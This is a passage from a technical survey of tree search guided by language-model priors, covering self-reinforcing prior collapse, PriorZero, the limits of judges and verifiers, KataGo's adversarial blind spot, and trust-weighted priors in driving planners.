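Suppose the prior is 0.95 for "left" and 0.05 for "slower". Every simulation of "left" returns 0.5. "Slower" would return 1, but the search gives it a default value of 0 until it has been tried. With c = 1 and 50 simulations, PUCT never tries "slower", so the visit-count target is 100% for "left" and 0% for "slower".

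The search has found no evidence against "slower", yet training now lowers its prior. If each round of search and training closes a tenth of the gap between prior and target, and the budget stays at 50, the prior develops as follows:

| Rounds of training | P(slower) | Simulations needed for a first try |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 140 |
| 10 | 0.017 | 930 |
| 20 | 0.006 | 7,100 |

Before training, a search with 150 simulations would have found the better action. After ten rounds of training it would not, so the planner is now worse at correcting this error than one with a frozen prior. Adding one to every action's visit count would keep the better action's prior from falling below 1/52, or 1.9%, but that is still far too low for a search with 50 simulations to find it.

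AlphaZero's random noise at the root can interrupt the loop. If it leads the search to try "slower" after 20 simulations, nearly all of the remaining 30 go to "slower" and the target rises to about 60%. Training on similar situations can also raise the prior, since the same network is used for all of them. But neither is certain, and Danihelka and colleagues warn that AlphaZero can fail to improve its network if the search does not visit every action at the root. This may explain why MuZero learned nothing on the small Go board with 16 or fewer simulations per move.

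The breadth of the training target can matter even when the search succeeds. *Long-Horizon Multi-Object Rearrangement via Distilled Tree Search over Continuous Actions* (2026) compares two ways of training a robot's policy on its own search trees. Later searches succeeded 32.3% of the time when the training data included only actions from successful plans, and 52.8% when it included every feasible action in the tree. The narrower data left out partial plans that had made good progress without reaching the goal. AlphaGo's developers similarly found that the more varied human-trained network made a better prior than the stronger self-play network.

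### What value should an untried action get?

A softmax of values needs a number for every action, including those the search never tried. The program can choose this number separately from the default it used during the search. In the two-action example with λ = 0.1, the choice determines whether "slower" gains or loses probability:

| Value assigned to "slower" | Softmax of values | Prior times softmax |
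|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 0.04% |
| 0.25 | 7.6% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 (same as "left") | 50% | 5% |
| 1 | 99% | 89% |

If "slower" is assigned a value of 0, both versions push its prior below the current 5%, much as visit counts do. With 0.25, the plain softmax raises it slightly. But the plain softmax ignores the prior, which causes trouble when there are many actions. If a household robot has tried one action worth 0.5 and assigns 0.25 to each of 299 untried actions, the plain softmax gives the untried actions a combined 96% of the probability. Multiplying by the prior avoids this problem. "Slower" then keeps its 5% only if its assigned value is at least as high as that of "left".

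### Completed values in Gumbel MuZero

The solution that Danihelka and colleagues chose for Gumbel MuZero is to give every untried action the average value of the prior policy,

v = Σ P(a)·q(a)

where q(a) is the true value of each action. Tried actions keep the values the search found. The training target is then

π(a) ∝ P(a)·exp( (50 + n_max)·Q_completed(a) )

with n_max the visit count of the most visited action. This is the policy-first solution with λ = 1/(50 + n_max), so the prior's influence is already weak after a few dozen simulations.

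The case where the search has tried only "left" shows most clearly why v is chosen. v is the average value of all the actions, weighted by the prior, so if "left" is worth less than v, the other actions must on average be worth more than "left". The program can therefore shift probability in the right direction without having tried them. Danihelka and colleagues prove that with correct values, this target is never worse on average than the prior it replaces. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that such a guarantee is unusual for tree search.

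In the example, v is 0.95·0.5 + 0.05·1 = 0.525. "Left" falls slightly short of it, and the target for "slower" rises from 5% to 39% although no simulation has tried it. But this requires knowing v exactly, and the program only has an estimate v̂ from a value network. Danihelka and colleagues found that the raw estimate worked less well than a mixture with the search results:

v_mix = (v̂ + N·q̄) / (1 + N)

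Here q̄ is the average value of the tried actions, weighted by their priors. After 50 simulations of "left", even a perfect v̂ of 0.525 gives v_mix ≈ 0.5005 and a target of 5.2% for "slower". So in this example, completed values stop the decline but hardly reverse it.

Giving an unvisited action an estimated value does not always stop it from losing nearly all its probability. Suppose the prior is 0.65 for "left", 0.30 for "keep speed" and 0.05 for "slower", and the search finds values of 0.5 and 0.7 for the first two. "Slower" then gets an estimated value of about 0.56. If the most visited action has 30 visits, the target probability for "slower" is only 0.0003%, because the exponential magnifies the gap between its value and that of "keep speed". For Atari games, Danihelka and colleagues multiplied the exponent by a tenth, which would leave "slower" with 3.7% in this example. The guarantee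 of improvement applies to the policy's average value, so the best action can still lose almost all its probability. The guarantee also depends, as *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026) points out, on reliable value estimates and correct backing up of returns. If the evaluator overrates a dangerous manoeuvre, distillation transfers that error to the prior.

This matters less with five driving actions, because Gumbel MuZero's search can try all of them at the root. It matters for a robot that has hundreds of actions and can try only 16 of them in each search.

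A training target that keeps some probability on untried actions is unsuitable for choosing the next action. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* warns that completed values can give untried actions a large share of the probability, which may be catastrophic where one bad move ends the run. Its program therefore trains the prior on the full distribution but chooses only among actions the search has tried. A self-driving car could likewise keep some probability on an untried lane change for the next search to examine, without making the change based on a guessed value.

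### Guaranteeing simulations to unlikely actions

Another way to break the loop is to change which actions the search tries. In *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, Frankston and Howard (2026) divide the simulations at each node in proportion to the prior, rounding up or down at random. With 50 simulations, one evaluates the root and 49 go to the actions. An action with a prior of 0.05, such as "slower", gets two or three of them, so the search always tries it. If those simulations return 1, the target for "slower" is 73%, which Frankston and Howard compute using Grill and colleagues' formula. An action with a prior of 0.01 gets a simulation in about half of all searches. When it gets none, its target is zero, but the next search has the same chance of trying it unless training has lowered the prior.

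The search cannot move simulations to whatever looks promising, but it lets the computer evaluate many positions at once. In Connect-4, Dots-and-Boxes and Othello, networks trained this way matched the quality of AlphaZero-style networks in about a third of the training time.

### PriorZero: a language model that learns from a world model

All these programs train a network from random weights to supply both the prior and the values. PriorZero (Xiong et al., May 2026) adds a pretrained language model. It builds on UniZero, a MuZero-like program that learns a world model, a policy and a value function from its own play. For the language model, PriorZero uses Qwen2.5, with 3 billion parameters for text adventures and 7 billion for a grid world.

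At the root of each search, PriorZero averages the two policies:

P_root(a) = 0.5·P_world(a) + 0.5·P_LLM(a)

Xiong and colleagues give an example from the game Detective, in which the agent had repeatedly walked north into an empty closet and back out. The world model's policy still gave "north" 59% and "west", the way out, 24%, while the language model gave "north" 2% and "west" 95%. The mixture gives "north" about 31% and "west" about 60%, which directs the search out of the loop.

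Averaging probabilities also helps when one of the two policies gives an action too little probability. If the world model gives an action 0.10 and the language model gives it zero, the action still has a probability of 0.05 at the root, so the search takes about four times as long to first try it as it would at 0.10, but does eventually try it. Averaging also protects the search from a self-confirming loop in the world model's policy, as long as the language model still gives a high probability to the action that the world model's policy leaves out.

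To obtain the prior, the program first instructs the language model to analyse the situation neutrally, without committing to an action. It then scores every permitted action as a continuation of that analysis. Xiong and colleagues chose this order because a model that has already picked an action tends to justify it in its reasoning. Each score is the action's average log-probability per token, the same correction that favoured multi-token words in Tan and colleagues' kitchen environment.

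Below the root, only the world model's policy guides the search. The language model can read the root, which corresponds to a real text, but the later nodes are vectors predicted by the world model. These have no reliable description in words, so translating them into text would introduce systematic errors. Leaving the language model out also saves time, since it produces one prior per decision and isn't used in the 25 simulations that follow. However, the language model then cannot help if the world model's policy overlooks an important second step.

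### Training on advantages

The two parts of PriorZero learn in different ways. The world model's policy learns to match the visit counts, as in AlphaZero. The language model learns from the advantage of each action the agent took, which measures how much better things went than expected:

A = r₀ + γ·r₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹·rₙ₋₁ + γⁿ·v(sₙ) − v(s₀)

The advantage estimate A adds up n real rewards and the world model's value for the state reached after them, then subtracts its value for the starting state. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard training method, makes the action more likely if A is positive and less likely if it is negative. PPO also removes the incentive to change a probability by more than 20% from its level before the update. A KL penalty, with the current policy as the first argument, discourages the policy from moving away from a frozen copy of the original language model.

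Xiong and colleagues decided against training the language model to imitate the search directly. Imitation always raises the probability of whatever action the search chose, so it would copy noisy early results into the model. Training on an advantage can also lower the probability of the chosen action.

In practice, PriorZero lowers the probability of actions that went worse than expected less often than the description suggests. It rescales the advantages to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, then mixes them with a reward for correct formatting. In the text adventures, each has a weight of one half, so a correctly formatted answer becomes less likely only if its advantage is more than one standard deviation below average. Many actions that went somewhat worse than expected still gain probability, much as they would under imitation.

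Advantages do not solve the problem of untried actions either, because an action the agent never takes has no advantage to learn from. The KL penalty does little to keep such actions in the prior. If the frozen copy gives "slower" a probability of 5% and training reduces it to zero, KL(P‖P_frozen) is only ln(1/0.95) ≈ 0.05. PriorZero weights this term by 0.01 in the text adventures, so the penalty for losing the action entirely would be about 0.0005.

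The language model's training signal is only as good as the world model's values. PriorZero therefore trains the world model alone at first, then alternates between 2,000 updates of the world model and 200 of the language model. In the grid world, it alternates between 500 and 100 updates, respectively.

### What PriorZero achieved

Xiong and colleagues compared PriorZero with plain UniZero on four text adventures from the Jericho collection, using three training runs with different random seeds. In Acorncourt and Omniquest, PriorZero reached high scores much earlier. In Detective, UniZero was strong at first, but PriorZero overtook it. In Zork1, the longest game, PriorZero finished with the higher score. The language model playing alone also improved during training in all four games.

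The visit counts in Zork1 suggest that PriorZero avoided the self-confirming loop there. Early in training, its visits were more concentrated than UniZero's, as one would expect from an informative prior. Later they were more spread out, while its score remained higher. However, replacing the language model with a uniform distribution would also have spread the visits, and the published ablations do not include that comparison.

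On BabyAI, a grid world with instructions such as "go to the red ball", PriorZero's average return over 18 levels was 0.82, against 0.79 for UniZero. Most of the benefit came from a few levels. On SynthLoc, where the instructions describe objects by their location, UniZero scored 0 and PriorZero 0.96. That level alone would add 0.053 to the average, more than the reported difference of 0.03. The figures don't match exactly, perhaps because the per-level results come from two seeds and the overall average from three. The language model seems to have helped most where the main difficulty was understanding the instruction. On several tasks that span multiple rooms, the trained language model scored close to 0 without search, while the full system scored at least 0.90.

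When Xiong and colleagues froze the language model, it still gave useful guidance early on, especially in Zork1. But performance levelled off below that of the full system, and the final results were poor even in the simpler Detective. One likely reason is that the language model's weight stayed at one half. If the frozen model gives the best action no probability, that action's prior at the root can never exceed 0.5, however much the world model has learned. Reducing the language model's weight over time might have helped, even without training it further.

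Training the language model too early did more harm than not training it at all. Another variant trained it on the world model's values from the start, when those values were mostly noise. That variant did only moderately well in Detective and collapsed completely in Zork1. The bad values had damaged the prior, and a damaged prior leads the agent to collect worse data for the world model. The curves for failed variants come from a single seed because preliminary runs had already convinced Xiong and colleagues that those variants did not work. One run shows that such a collapse can happen, but not how often it would, or whether the initial delay in training the language model would prevent it without the ten-to-one schedule.

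## Which errors search corrects and which it inherits

A single search has the same weakness as PriorZero's training: it can only correct the prior with values that may themselves be wrong. More simulations remove a prior's error under three conditions:

- The best action, and each later step that makes it the best, has a positive probability of being tried.
- The world model and the evaluator give correct returns on average.
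- The budget is large enough to reach the action and confirm its value.

This assumes a rule such as PUCT, where the prior's weight shrinks as the search proceeds. Under a constant KL penalty, part of the error remains even if all three conditions hold.

### An error bound with three terms

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Play Games?*, turned most of these conditions into a formula for two-player games such as chess. Their language model has two jobs. It suggests a move 20 times per position, and the search considers only the suggested moves. It can also score the positions where the search reaches its depth limit. After N simulations, the error in the estimated value of the current position is at most of the order of

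γ^H·e_score + e_list/(1 − γ) + K/√N

H is the search depth and K is the number of moves on the list. e_score is the largest scoring error in any position, and e_list is the largest loss that a missing move can cause in any position.

More simulations shrink K/√N towards zero but don't change the other two terms. A deeper search reduces the scoring-error term only by discounting it more. Omissions can recur at every step, so the formula divides the loss from them by 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99, a loss of 0.01 per position can add up to 1. The formula has no term for errors in the world model because the rules of chess fix exactly what each move does, but a driving planner would need one.

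Guo and colleagues first tested the method on checkmate puzzles, where the rules also decide who has won. GPT-3.5 only supplied the moves. The table gives the percentage solved, out of 100 puzzles per row:

| Moves to checkmate | GPT-3.5 alone | Plain search, 10,000 simulations | GPT-3.5's moves, 50 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 33 | 74 |
| 4 | 15 | 10 | 67 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 19 |
| 6 | 4 | 0 | 24 |
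| 7 | 1 | 0 | 37 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 43 |

GPT-3.5's most frequent suggestion was usually wrong, but the right move was often among the 20 suggestions, and the search could find it by using the rules to eliminate the others. The remaining puzzles could have gone unsolved because the right moves were not suggested or because the budget was small, and the results don't show which.

In full games, the search stopped after ten steps, long before the game ended, so the planner scored the positions it reached by combining GPT-4's evaluation with a count of the pieces' values. It averaged 0.78 and 0.73 points per game against the two weakest levels of the chess engine Stockfish, compared with 0.35 and 0.15 for GPT-4 alone. No version of the planner used GPT-4's moves with only the piece count, so it is unclear whether GPT-4's scores helped.

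### Breaking the conditions on the highway

Suppose "slower" has a value of 0.70 and "keep speed" has a value of 0.62. If the language model never outputs "slower", the planner chooses "keep speed" unless smoothing gives "slower" some probability.

An omission in the belief is more dangerous. Suppose that in one in five such situations a motorcycle is hidden in front of the van. Moving left to overtake is worth 0.8 if the road in front of the van is clear and −0.6 if the car cuts back in and hits the motorcycle, so its true value is 0.8·0.8 + 0.2·(−0.6) = 0.52, the lowest of the three. If the language model's belief gives the motorcycle zero probability, every simulation starts on an empty road, Q(left) approaches 0.8, and the planner overtakes.

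A floor of 0.001, like the one LLM-MCTS set for every location, would hardly affect the current decision. Even if all 50 simulations tried "left", the chance that any of them included the motorcycle would be only 5%, and a single crash would still leave the average at 0.77. The floor matters more for later decisions. If the car then detects something that is 1,000 times as likely with a motorcycle there as without one, Bayes' theorem raises the probability of a motorcycle from 0.001 to about 0.5, whereas a probability of zero would stay at zero.

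The world model can cause the same mistake even when the belief is right. Suppose the left lane holds a visible car whose driver will brake 80% of the time, and "left" is worth 0.8 if the driver brakes and −0.6 otherwise. Its expected value is again 0.52. But a world model that always predicts the most likely reaction will always predict braking, so the search values "left" at 0.8.

### A world model that keeps only the likeliest outcome

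RAP, the planner built around a single language model, has this flaw. Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023) tested it in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* on block-stacking puzzles that need two, four or six moves. With 20 simulations, LLaMA-33B solved 100%, 88% and 42% of them respectively, compared with 17%, 2% and 0% when it reasoned step by step without search. Each move in these puzzles has only one possible outcome to predict, because a block always ends up where the player puts it.

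*PlanU* (Deng, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes how RAP can misjudge actions whose outcomes are random. RAP asks the language model several times what will happen next and keeps the most frequent answer. In the paper's example, one stock earns a certain 0.9, while another earns 1 with a probability of 60% and otherwise nothing. A planner that keeps only the most likely outcome values the second stock at 1, though its average is 0.6. RAP chose badly here, even with a prompt that told it to consider uncertainty. When there are two possible outcomes, this method can ignore a crash that has a 49% probability.

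PlanU gives each outcome its own node in the tree. For every action it stores a set of quantiles, which describe how the returns are spread, and it sets them all to the language model's probability for the action at the start. It takes the next states from the environment itself and not from the model's predictions. Deng and colleagues tested it on block-stacking puzzles in which every move failed 20% of the time. With the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B, the success rates in percent were:

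| Moves needed | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAP | 89.2 | 51.4 | 16.6 | 0.0 |
| PlanU | 100.0 | 80.3 | 55.9 | 21.7 |

With two other models, the advantage on the longest puzzles was smaller for one (23.8% against 17.5%) and absent for the other (19.6% each). PlanU's access to real outcomes makes it hard to tell how much the quantiles contributed. A car cannot try a lane change repeatedly and return to the start, so it would need a simulator that reproduces how differently drivers react. With such a simulator, even an ordinary average would give 0.6 for the second stock. The quantiles also do not make PlanU cautious, because by default it ranks actions by their average return.

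Better averaging cannot compensate for a wrong world model. *Doubly Robust Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Liu and Beam, 2025) combines ordinary simulation averages with a second estimate that is correct on average if either of its two inputs is correct. In a simulated household where language models supplied both the policy and the world model, this combination raised success on compound tasks from 10.3% to 20.7%. But all the inputs come from returns inside the same world model, so they would all reflect the same wrong prediction.

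### Choosing the best of many noisy scores

When the errors come from the evaluator, more search can make the decision worse. Suppose a planner compares plans that are all worth 0.5, and the evaluator adds an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each score. On average, the largest error is about 1.5 standard deviations among ten plans and about 2.5 among 100. The plan with the highest score therefore appears to be worth about 0.65 with ten plans and 0.75 with 100, though it is no better than the others.

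The planner can also choose a cautious plan that is worth 0.7 and that the evaluator scores correctly. With ten of the mediocre plans, the chance that at least one scores higher than the cautious plan is 21%. With 100, it is 90%. The planner therefore becomes much more likely to choose a bad plan as it examines more of the mediocre ones.

Averaging repeated simulations reduces the error only if the error changes from one simulation to the next. Averaging 25 independent scores would reduce the standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.02, but a trained value network gives the same state the same score every time. Tree search averages over many states below each action, which cancels some of the errors. But it also runs more simulations through the states that the network overrates, as may have happened in the ReSCALE experiments, and this biases the average upwards.

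Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, measured how much search loses when an imperfect verifier chooses which partial solutions to discard. They used beam search, which extends several partial solutions one step at a time and keeps those that a trained verifier scores highest. They compared it with having the same 7-billion-parameter models write complete solutions independently, and counted a problem as solved if any solution was correct. Search did better with one solution per problem, but with 32 it trailed by about 20 percentage points on the MATH competition problems when the verifier predicted eventual success, and by nearly 30 when it checked individual steps.

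In 77% to 89% of the analysed failures, the verifier had at some step discarded every partial solution that could still have led to the right answer. This problem was worse on unfamiliar problems. On the hardest level of MATH, search fell short by 23.9 points when the training data included that level and by 32.8 points when they did not.

The measure favours independent solutions because it ignores the need to identify the correct one among the 32. Unlike Monte Carlo tree search, beam search also can't return to a discarded branch. The results therefore show how often the verifier misjudged good partial solutions, but not how much accuracy a different search would lose.

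### How accurate a judge has to be

*When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (Chen, White and colleagues, 2024) controlled the judge's accuracy directly. A language model wrote database queries or short programs for school mathematics. A simulated judge scored them using the correct answer, but with the score inverted at random in a fixed share of cases. The paper compared tree search with re-ranking, in which the model writes several complete programs and the judge picks one. Tree search did worse than re-ranking when the judge was right 80% of the time or less, and began to do better at about 90%.

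Part of the reason is that the search gives each step the highest score among its simulations. If five simulated programs are all wrong and the judge errs 20% of the time, the chance that at least one gets a high score is 67%. At a 10% error rate, it is 41%. The 90% threshold is specific to these tasks and this search. It could be higher for a real judge, whose errors tend to recur on similar programs instead of occurring at random.

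Real language models mostly fell short of that accuracy. Given one correct and one wrong program, GPT-4-Turbo scored the correct one higher about 76% of the time on both sets of database questions, and 94% of the time in mathematics. GPT-3.5 did so 67% and 64% of the time on the database questions. When GPT-3.5 was also told whether each query ran and what it returned, its accuracy rose to about 90%. This information came from running the query, so it did not depend on the language model's judgment.

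Even then, tree search answered 66.0% of the easier database questions correctly, compared with 67.0% for re-ranking. On the harder set, the two methods were almost equally accurate, but tree search took 263 seconds per question and re-ranking took 18. With a perfect judge, tree search reached 76.2% on the easier set and re-ranking reached 71.0%.

Chen and colleagues also examined 61 questions that tree search got wrong and re-ranking got right. In 35 of them, the judge had scored a wrong program above a correct one. In the other 26, the search stopped before finding a correct program. A longer search could help with those 26, but it would also produce more wrong programs that the judge might overrate.

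### When the proposer is also the judge

Suppose the prior favours a dangerous lane change in 10% of situations, and the judge approves 10% of dangerous lane changes. If the two errors are independent, they occur together in 1% of situations. If they have the same cause, such as an assumption that drivers always make room, they can occur together in 10%. The prior then directs the search to the actions that the judge overrates.

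Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured a judge's gain, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share that was correct before judging. They tested 37 language models on nine sets of problems. Suppose 70% of the proposals are correct and the judge accepts 90% of those. If it also accepts 20% of the wrong ones, then 0.63/(0.63 + 0.06), or 91%, of the accepted proposals are correct. If it accepts 80% of the wrong ones because it shares the proposer's mistakes, the figure is 72%, a gain of two points. If a planner keeps proposing until this second judge accepts, its accuracy will approach 72% but never exceed it.

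Models gained least from judging their own answers and most from judging answers from a different model family. A judge accepted more wrong answers when its own solutions were more similar to those of the model it judged. Training in step-by-step reasoning made models better at solving problems but reduced the gain from judging their own answers. One benign explanation is that such models already check their work while solving, as the Qwen3 models visibly did in 96% of their answers, so a second check finds fewer errors.

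Judging helped most in mathematics and logic puzzles, where a solution is often easier to check than to find. It helped less with factual questions, because checking an answer takes the same knowledge as giving it. Deciding whether a lane change is safe is probably more like answering a factual question. A model without information about how drivers behave at a certain junction will lack it both when proposing a lane change and when judging one.

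RAP's results also depend on information from outside the language model. Hao and colleagues compared three kinds of reward on the block-stacking puzzle:

| Reward | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| model's opinion of its own step | 14 |
| progress towards the goal | 21 |
| model's probability for the action | 46 |
| probability and progress | 88 |
| all three | 91 |

The progress reward counts how many goal conditions the predicted state meets, and the puzzle's rules supplied the list of permitted moves. RAP therefore had two sources of guidance that did not reflect the language model's preferences, and the model's ratings of its own steps added little.

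RAP uses the action's probability as a reward, so the prior becomes part of Q(a) and more simulations do not remove it, whereas in PUCT the prior only affects the bonus, which fades. On 300 school mathematics problems, adding this reward raised accuracy from 35.0% to 37.3% with one simulation but lowered it from 44.7% to 42.3% with ten. Each difference is only seven problems, but both are in the direction expected if the prior helps early on and hurts later.

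A second language model is not an independent judge. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. A stronger judge may therefore make fewer errors, but those it does make may be more likely to match the proposer's.

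*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. If ten judges' errors had a correlation of 0.78, averaging their scores would reduce the typical error by 10%, compared with 68% for independent judges. But these correlations overstate how far the models share mistakes, because each error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who gave every flip of a fair coin a 50% chance of heads would have perfectly correlated errors, even though neither had made a mistake.

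### Superhuman Go programs with a blind spot

In Go programs, an error shared by the prior and the value estimates can survive extensive search. KataGo, a superhuman program that works much like AlphaZero, uses one network for both. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent trained to exploit KataGo. The opponent wins because KataGo misjudges the safety of large groups of stones that form a ring. The paper's later revision reports wins even when KataGo used up to ten million visits per move. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

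KataGo's search uses the exact rules and detects finished games, so its world model is sound. But it stops long before most games end and relies on the network to evaluate the positions it reaches. If the network treats the ring as safe, it will overrate those positions and probably also give a low prior to the moves that reveal the danger. Ten million visits can be too few to overcome this. By the earlier estimate, finding two successive moves with priors of 1% can take 16 billion simulations if the first brings no visible benefit.

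KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from such attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the results. A newly trained attacker won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version, which used 4,096 visits per move. The developers then added positions from that attacker too. Another attacker, using a larger and more oblong ring, won 56% against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits. The original attack had won more often against the undefended program, so the extra training helped but did not remove the weakness.

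These attackers practised against KataGo until they found positions it misjudges, which ordinary opponents rarely reach. Other drivers do not search for a planner's weaknesses this way, but a car meets so many situations that a rare one could still expose an error that the prior and the evaluator share.

### Proof search, where a bad prior cannot produce a false result

In formal proof search, a language model suggests steps in a language such as Lean, where a program checks every step. The state is the list of statements still to be proved. The checker rejects invalid steps and applies valid ones, returning the new list. A proof is complete when the list is empty. The checker therefore serves as an exact world model and determines whether a proof is accepted.

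If the model gives a necessary step almost no probability, the search may still use up its budget on other steps and miss the proof. A learned value function that is wrong about which statements are nearly proved can waste computation in the same way. But neither error can lead the search to accept a false proof. In terms of the judge's gain, the share of wrong proposals accepted is zero, so every accepted proof is correct, whether the language model is right 70% or 0.1% of the time and whether the search makes ten attempts or 100.

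This guarantee covers only the formal statement. If someone mistranslates the original question into Lean, the checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong claim. Other automatic checks are weaker. Unit tests run a program only on selected inputs, so a wrong program can pass them, and a larger search has more chances to find one that does. Even so, Wei and colleagues report that in mathematics and programming, where such checks exist, tree search routinely improves results by 10% to 40% over a single attempt. They describe evaluators for tasks that depend on retrieved documents as fragile when noisy.

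When a driving planner evaluates a manoeuvre, it can check some things exactly, such as whether the car stays within the speed limit, but it can only predict whether the driver behind will brake.

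## Weighting the prior by trust

Trust weighting computes a trust score C for each decision, normally between 0 and 1, and uses it to strengthen or weaken the action prior. A planner that cannot check a language model's answer exactly can then rely on it less when there are signs that it is wrong. The settings described so far do not do this, because the smoothing weight ε and the penalty weight λ are the same for good and bad answers.

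Researchers first used such scores for human advisers. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) describes Advise, a 2013 method in which C is the probability that a teacher judges an action correctly. A teacher with a C of 0.5 is guessing. Suppose a teacher with C = 0.8 has called an action right two more times than wrong. If the action was equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand, Bayes' theorem gives odds of (0.8/0.2)² = 16 to 1 that it is right.

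C has to be accurate. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021) tested this in a small Pac-Man game with eight simulated trainers, whose reliability ranged from 0.2 to 0.9. A learner that estimated each trainer's C did better than one that assumed 0.8 for all of them. Even a trainer who was always wrong was as useful as one who was always right, once the learner knew the trainer was always wrong. With language models, C is often a measure of consistency or confidence instead of a probability of being right, so a value of 0.8 has no meaning beyond its effect in the planner's formulas.

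### Three ways to apply a trust score

The simplest form is the uniform mixture that also smooths votes, with ε = 1 − C:

P_C(a) = C·P(a) + (1 − C)/|A|

The second raises each probability to the power C and renormalises:

P_C(a) = P(a)^C / Σ P(b)^C

The third leaves the prior alone and multiplies the PUCT bonus by C:

Q(a) + c·C·P(a)·√N / (1 + n(a))

Suppose the prior is 0.96 for "left" and 0.01 for each of the other four driving actions. As before, c is 1 and Q(left) is 0.5 above the default value. The table shows the adjusted prior of "slower" and the number of simulations before PUCT first tries anything other than "left":

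| C | P(slower), mixing | P(slower), power | Wait, mixing | Wait, power | Wait, scaled bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 2,700 | 2,700 | 2,700 |
| 0.9 | 0.029 | 0.015 | 360 | 1,200 | 3,300 |
| 0.5 | 0.105 | 0.072 | 33 | 66 | 10,200 |
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 8 | 8 | never |

Lower trust widens the search with mixing or a power, but narrows it when trust scales the bonus, because scaling has the same effect as reducing the exploration constant c. Scaling does weaken the prior in one sense. In the analysis by Grill and colleagues, it multiplies the regularisation strength λ by C, so the visit shares depend more on the values Q(a). That helps once the search has measured those values, but the Q(a) of an untried action is only a default, so the planner relies on that default instead of the language model.

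The power form multiplies the log-odds between any two actions by C. This suits a policy-first KL penalty, where "slower" has to overcome a handicap of λ·ln(P(left)/P(slower)), because a C of 0.5 halves that handicap. A C of 0.5 also gives the square-root flattening that Rosin derived. But the power form leaves a prior of zero at zero for any C above zero, whereas mixing gives every action some probability.

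The effect also depends on the number of actions. If the remaining 4% is spread over 299 actions instead of four, mixing at C = 0.5 gives "left" 48%, but the power form gives it only 22%. A household planner that uses the power form could therefore lose much of the language model's guidance after a slight reduction in trust.

The second ingredient of a mixture can also be another policy. PriorZero mixes its language model with the world model's policy and always gives each half the weight. Bhatta, Dangol and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware LLM-Guided Policy Shaping for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, varied the weight instead. Their agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a grid world. It got advice from BERT, a small language model that they had trained to copy an exact route planner. The program runs BERT eight times with random parts of the network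 switched off, averages the resulting action probabilities and computes their entropy,

H = −Σ p(a)·ln p(a)

The entropy H is zero when one action has all the probability and highest when all actions are equally likely. The program rescales H to lie between 0 and 1, then weights the advice by 1 − H and the agent's own policy by H.

On the larger grid, the agent reached the goal in 99.7% of 1,000 training episodes, compared with 72.3% without the uncertainty estimate and 0% without advice. These figures come from a single random seed. BERT also chose the same action as the route planner in 99.17% of states, so the experiment hardly tested the effect of confident errors. In the example above, the rescaled entropy is 0.14, so "left" would keep 86% of its influence even if it were a mistake.

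Miłosz and colleagues raised their chess network's policy to a power during self-play to control how decisively it played. The exponent is 1/τ, where τ is the entropy of the network's forecast of a win, draw or loss. In a balanced opening with τ = 0.89, the exponent is 1.12 and hardly changes the policy. When the forecast is almost certain, τ approaches zero and the most probable move gets nearly all the probability. The exponent therefore depends on how certain the forecast is, which is not evidence that the policy's most probable move is right.

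Uncertainty can also enlarge the PUCT bonus. *W2S-AlignTree* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used tree search to steer a strong language model's text towards the preferences of a weaker, already trained one. It multiplied the bonus by 1 + w·H, where H is an entropy and w a constant, so the search widens when the strong model is unsure. The full method raised Llama3-8B's score on a summarisation task from 1.89 to 2.19. This correction has little effect on an overconfident prior. The example prior has an entropy of only 0.22, so with w = 1 the wait would fall from 2,700 simulations to about 1,900.

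### How C-TRAIL computes trust

C-TRAIL, the driving planner that Cui and colleagues published in March 2026, uses a trust score in both its prior and its selection rule. Before each decision, it sends GPT-4o the position, speed and acceleration of every nearby vehicle. The model outputs one of the five actions as a recommendation and labels each vehicle's position relative to the car with one of eight relations, such as "ahead" or "left back". C-TRAIL queries the model five times, with some randomness in the answers.

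The first part of the score measures how well the five answers agree. For each vehicle it is

c_i = max p_k − 0.3·H(p)

where p_k is the share of answers that chose relation k and H(p) is the entropy of these shares. If all five answers agree, the vehicle's trust is 1. A four-to-one split gives 0.65 and a three-to-two split 0.40. If all five answers differ, the result is −0.28, since the formula has no floor at zero. The program averages these scores over all vehicles to get c_LLM.

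This score measures agreement on the relations between vehicles, not on the recommended action. If the five answers agree on where every vehicle is but disagree about whether to move left, c_LLM is still 1. It is also 1 if all five answers contain the same mistake.

The second part checks whether the recommended action is physically plausible:

c_kin = ¼·(1 − |Δv|/40) + ¼·exp(−0.5·|Δacc|) + ¼·cos Δθ + ¼·L

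Here Δv, Δacc and Δθ are the differences in speed, acceleration and heading between the state predicted for the recommended action and the state actually observed. L is 1 if the lane is consistent and 0 if it is not. The two parts then combine into

C = c_LLM·σ(κ·(c_kin − η))

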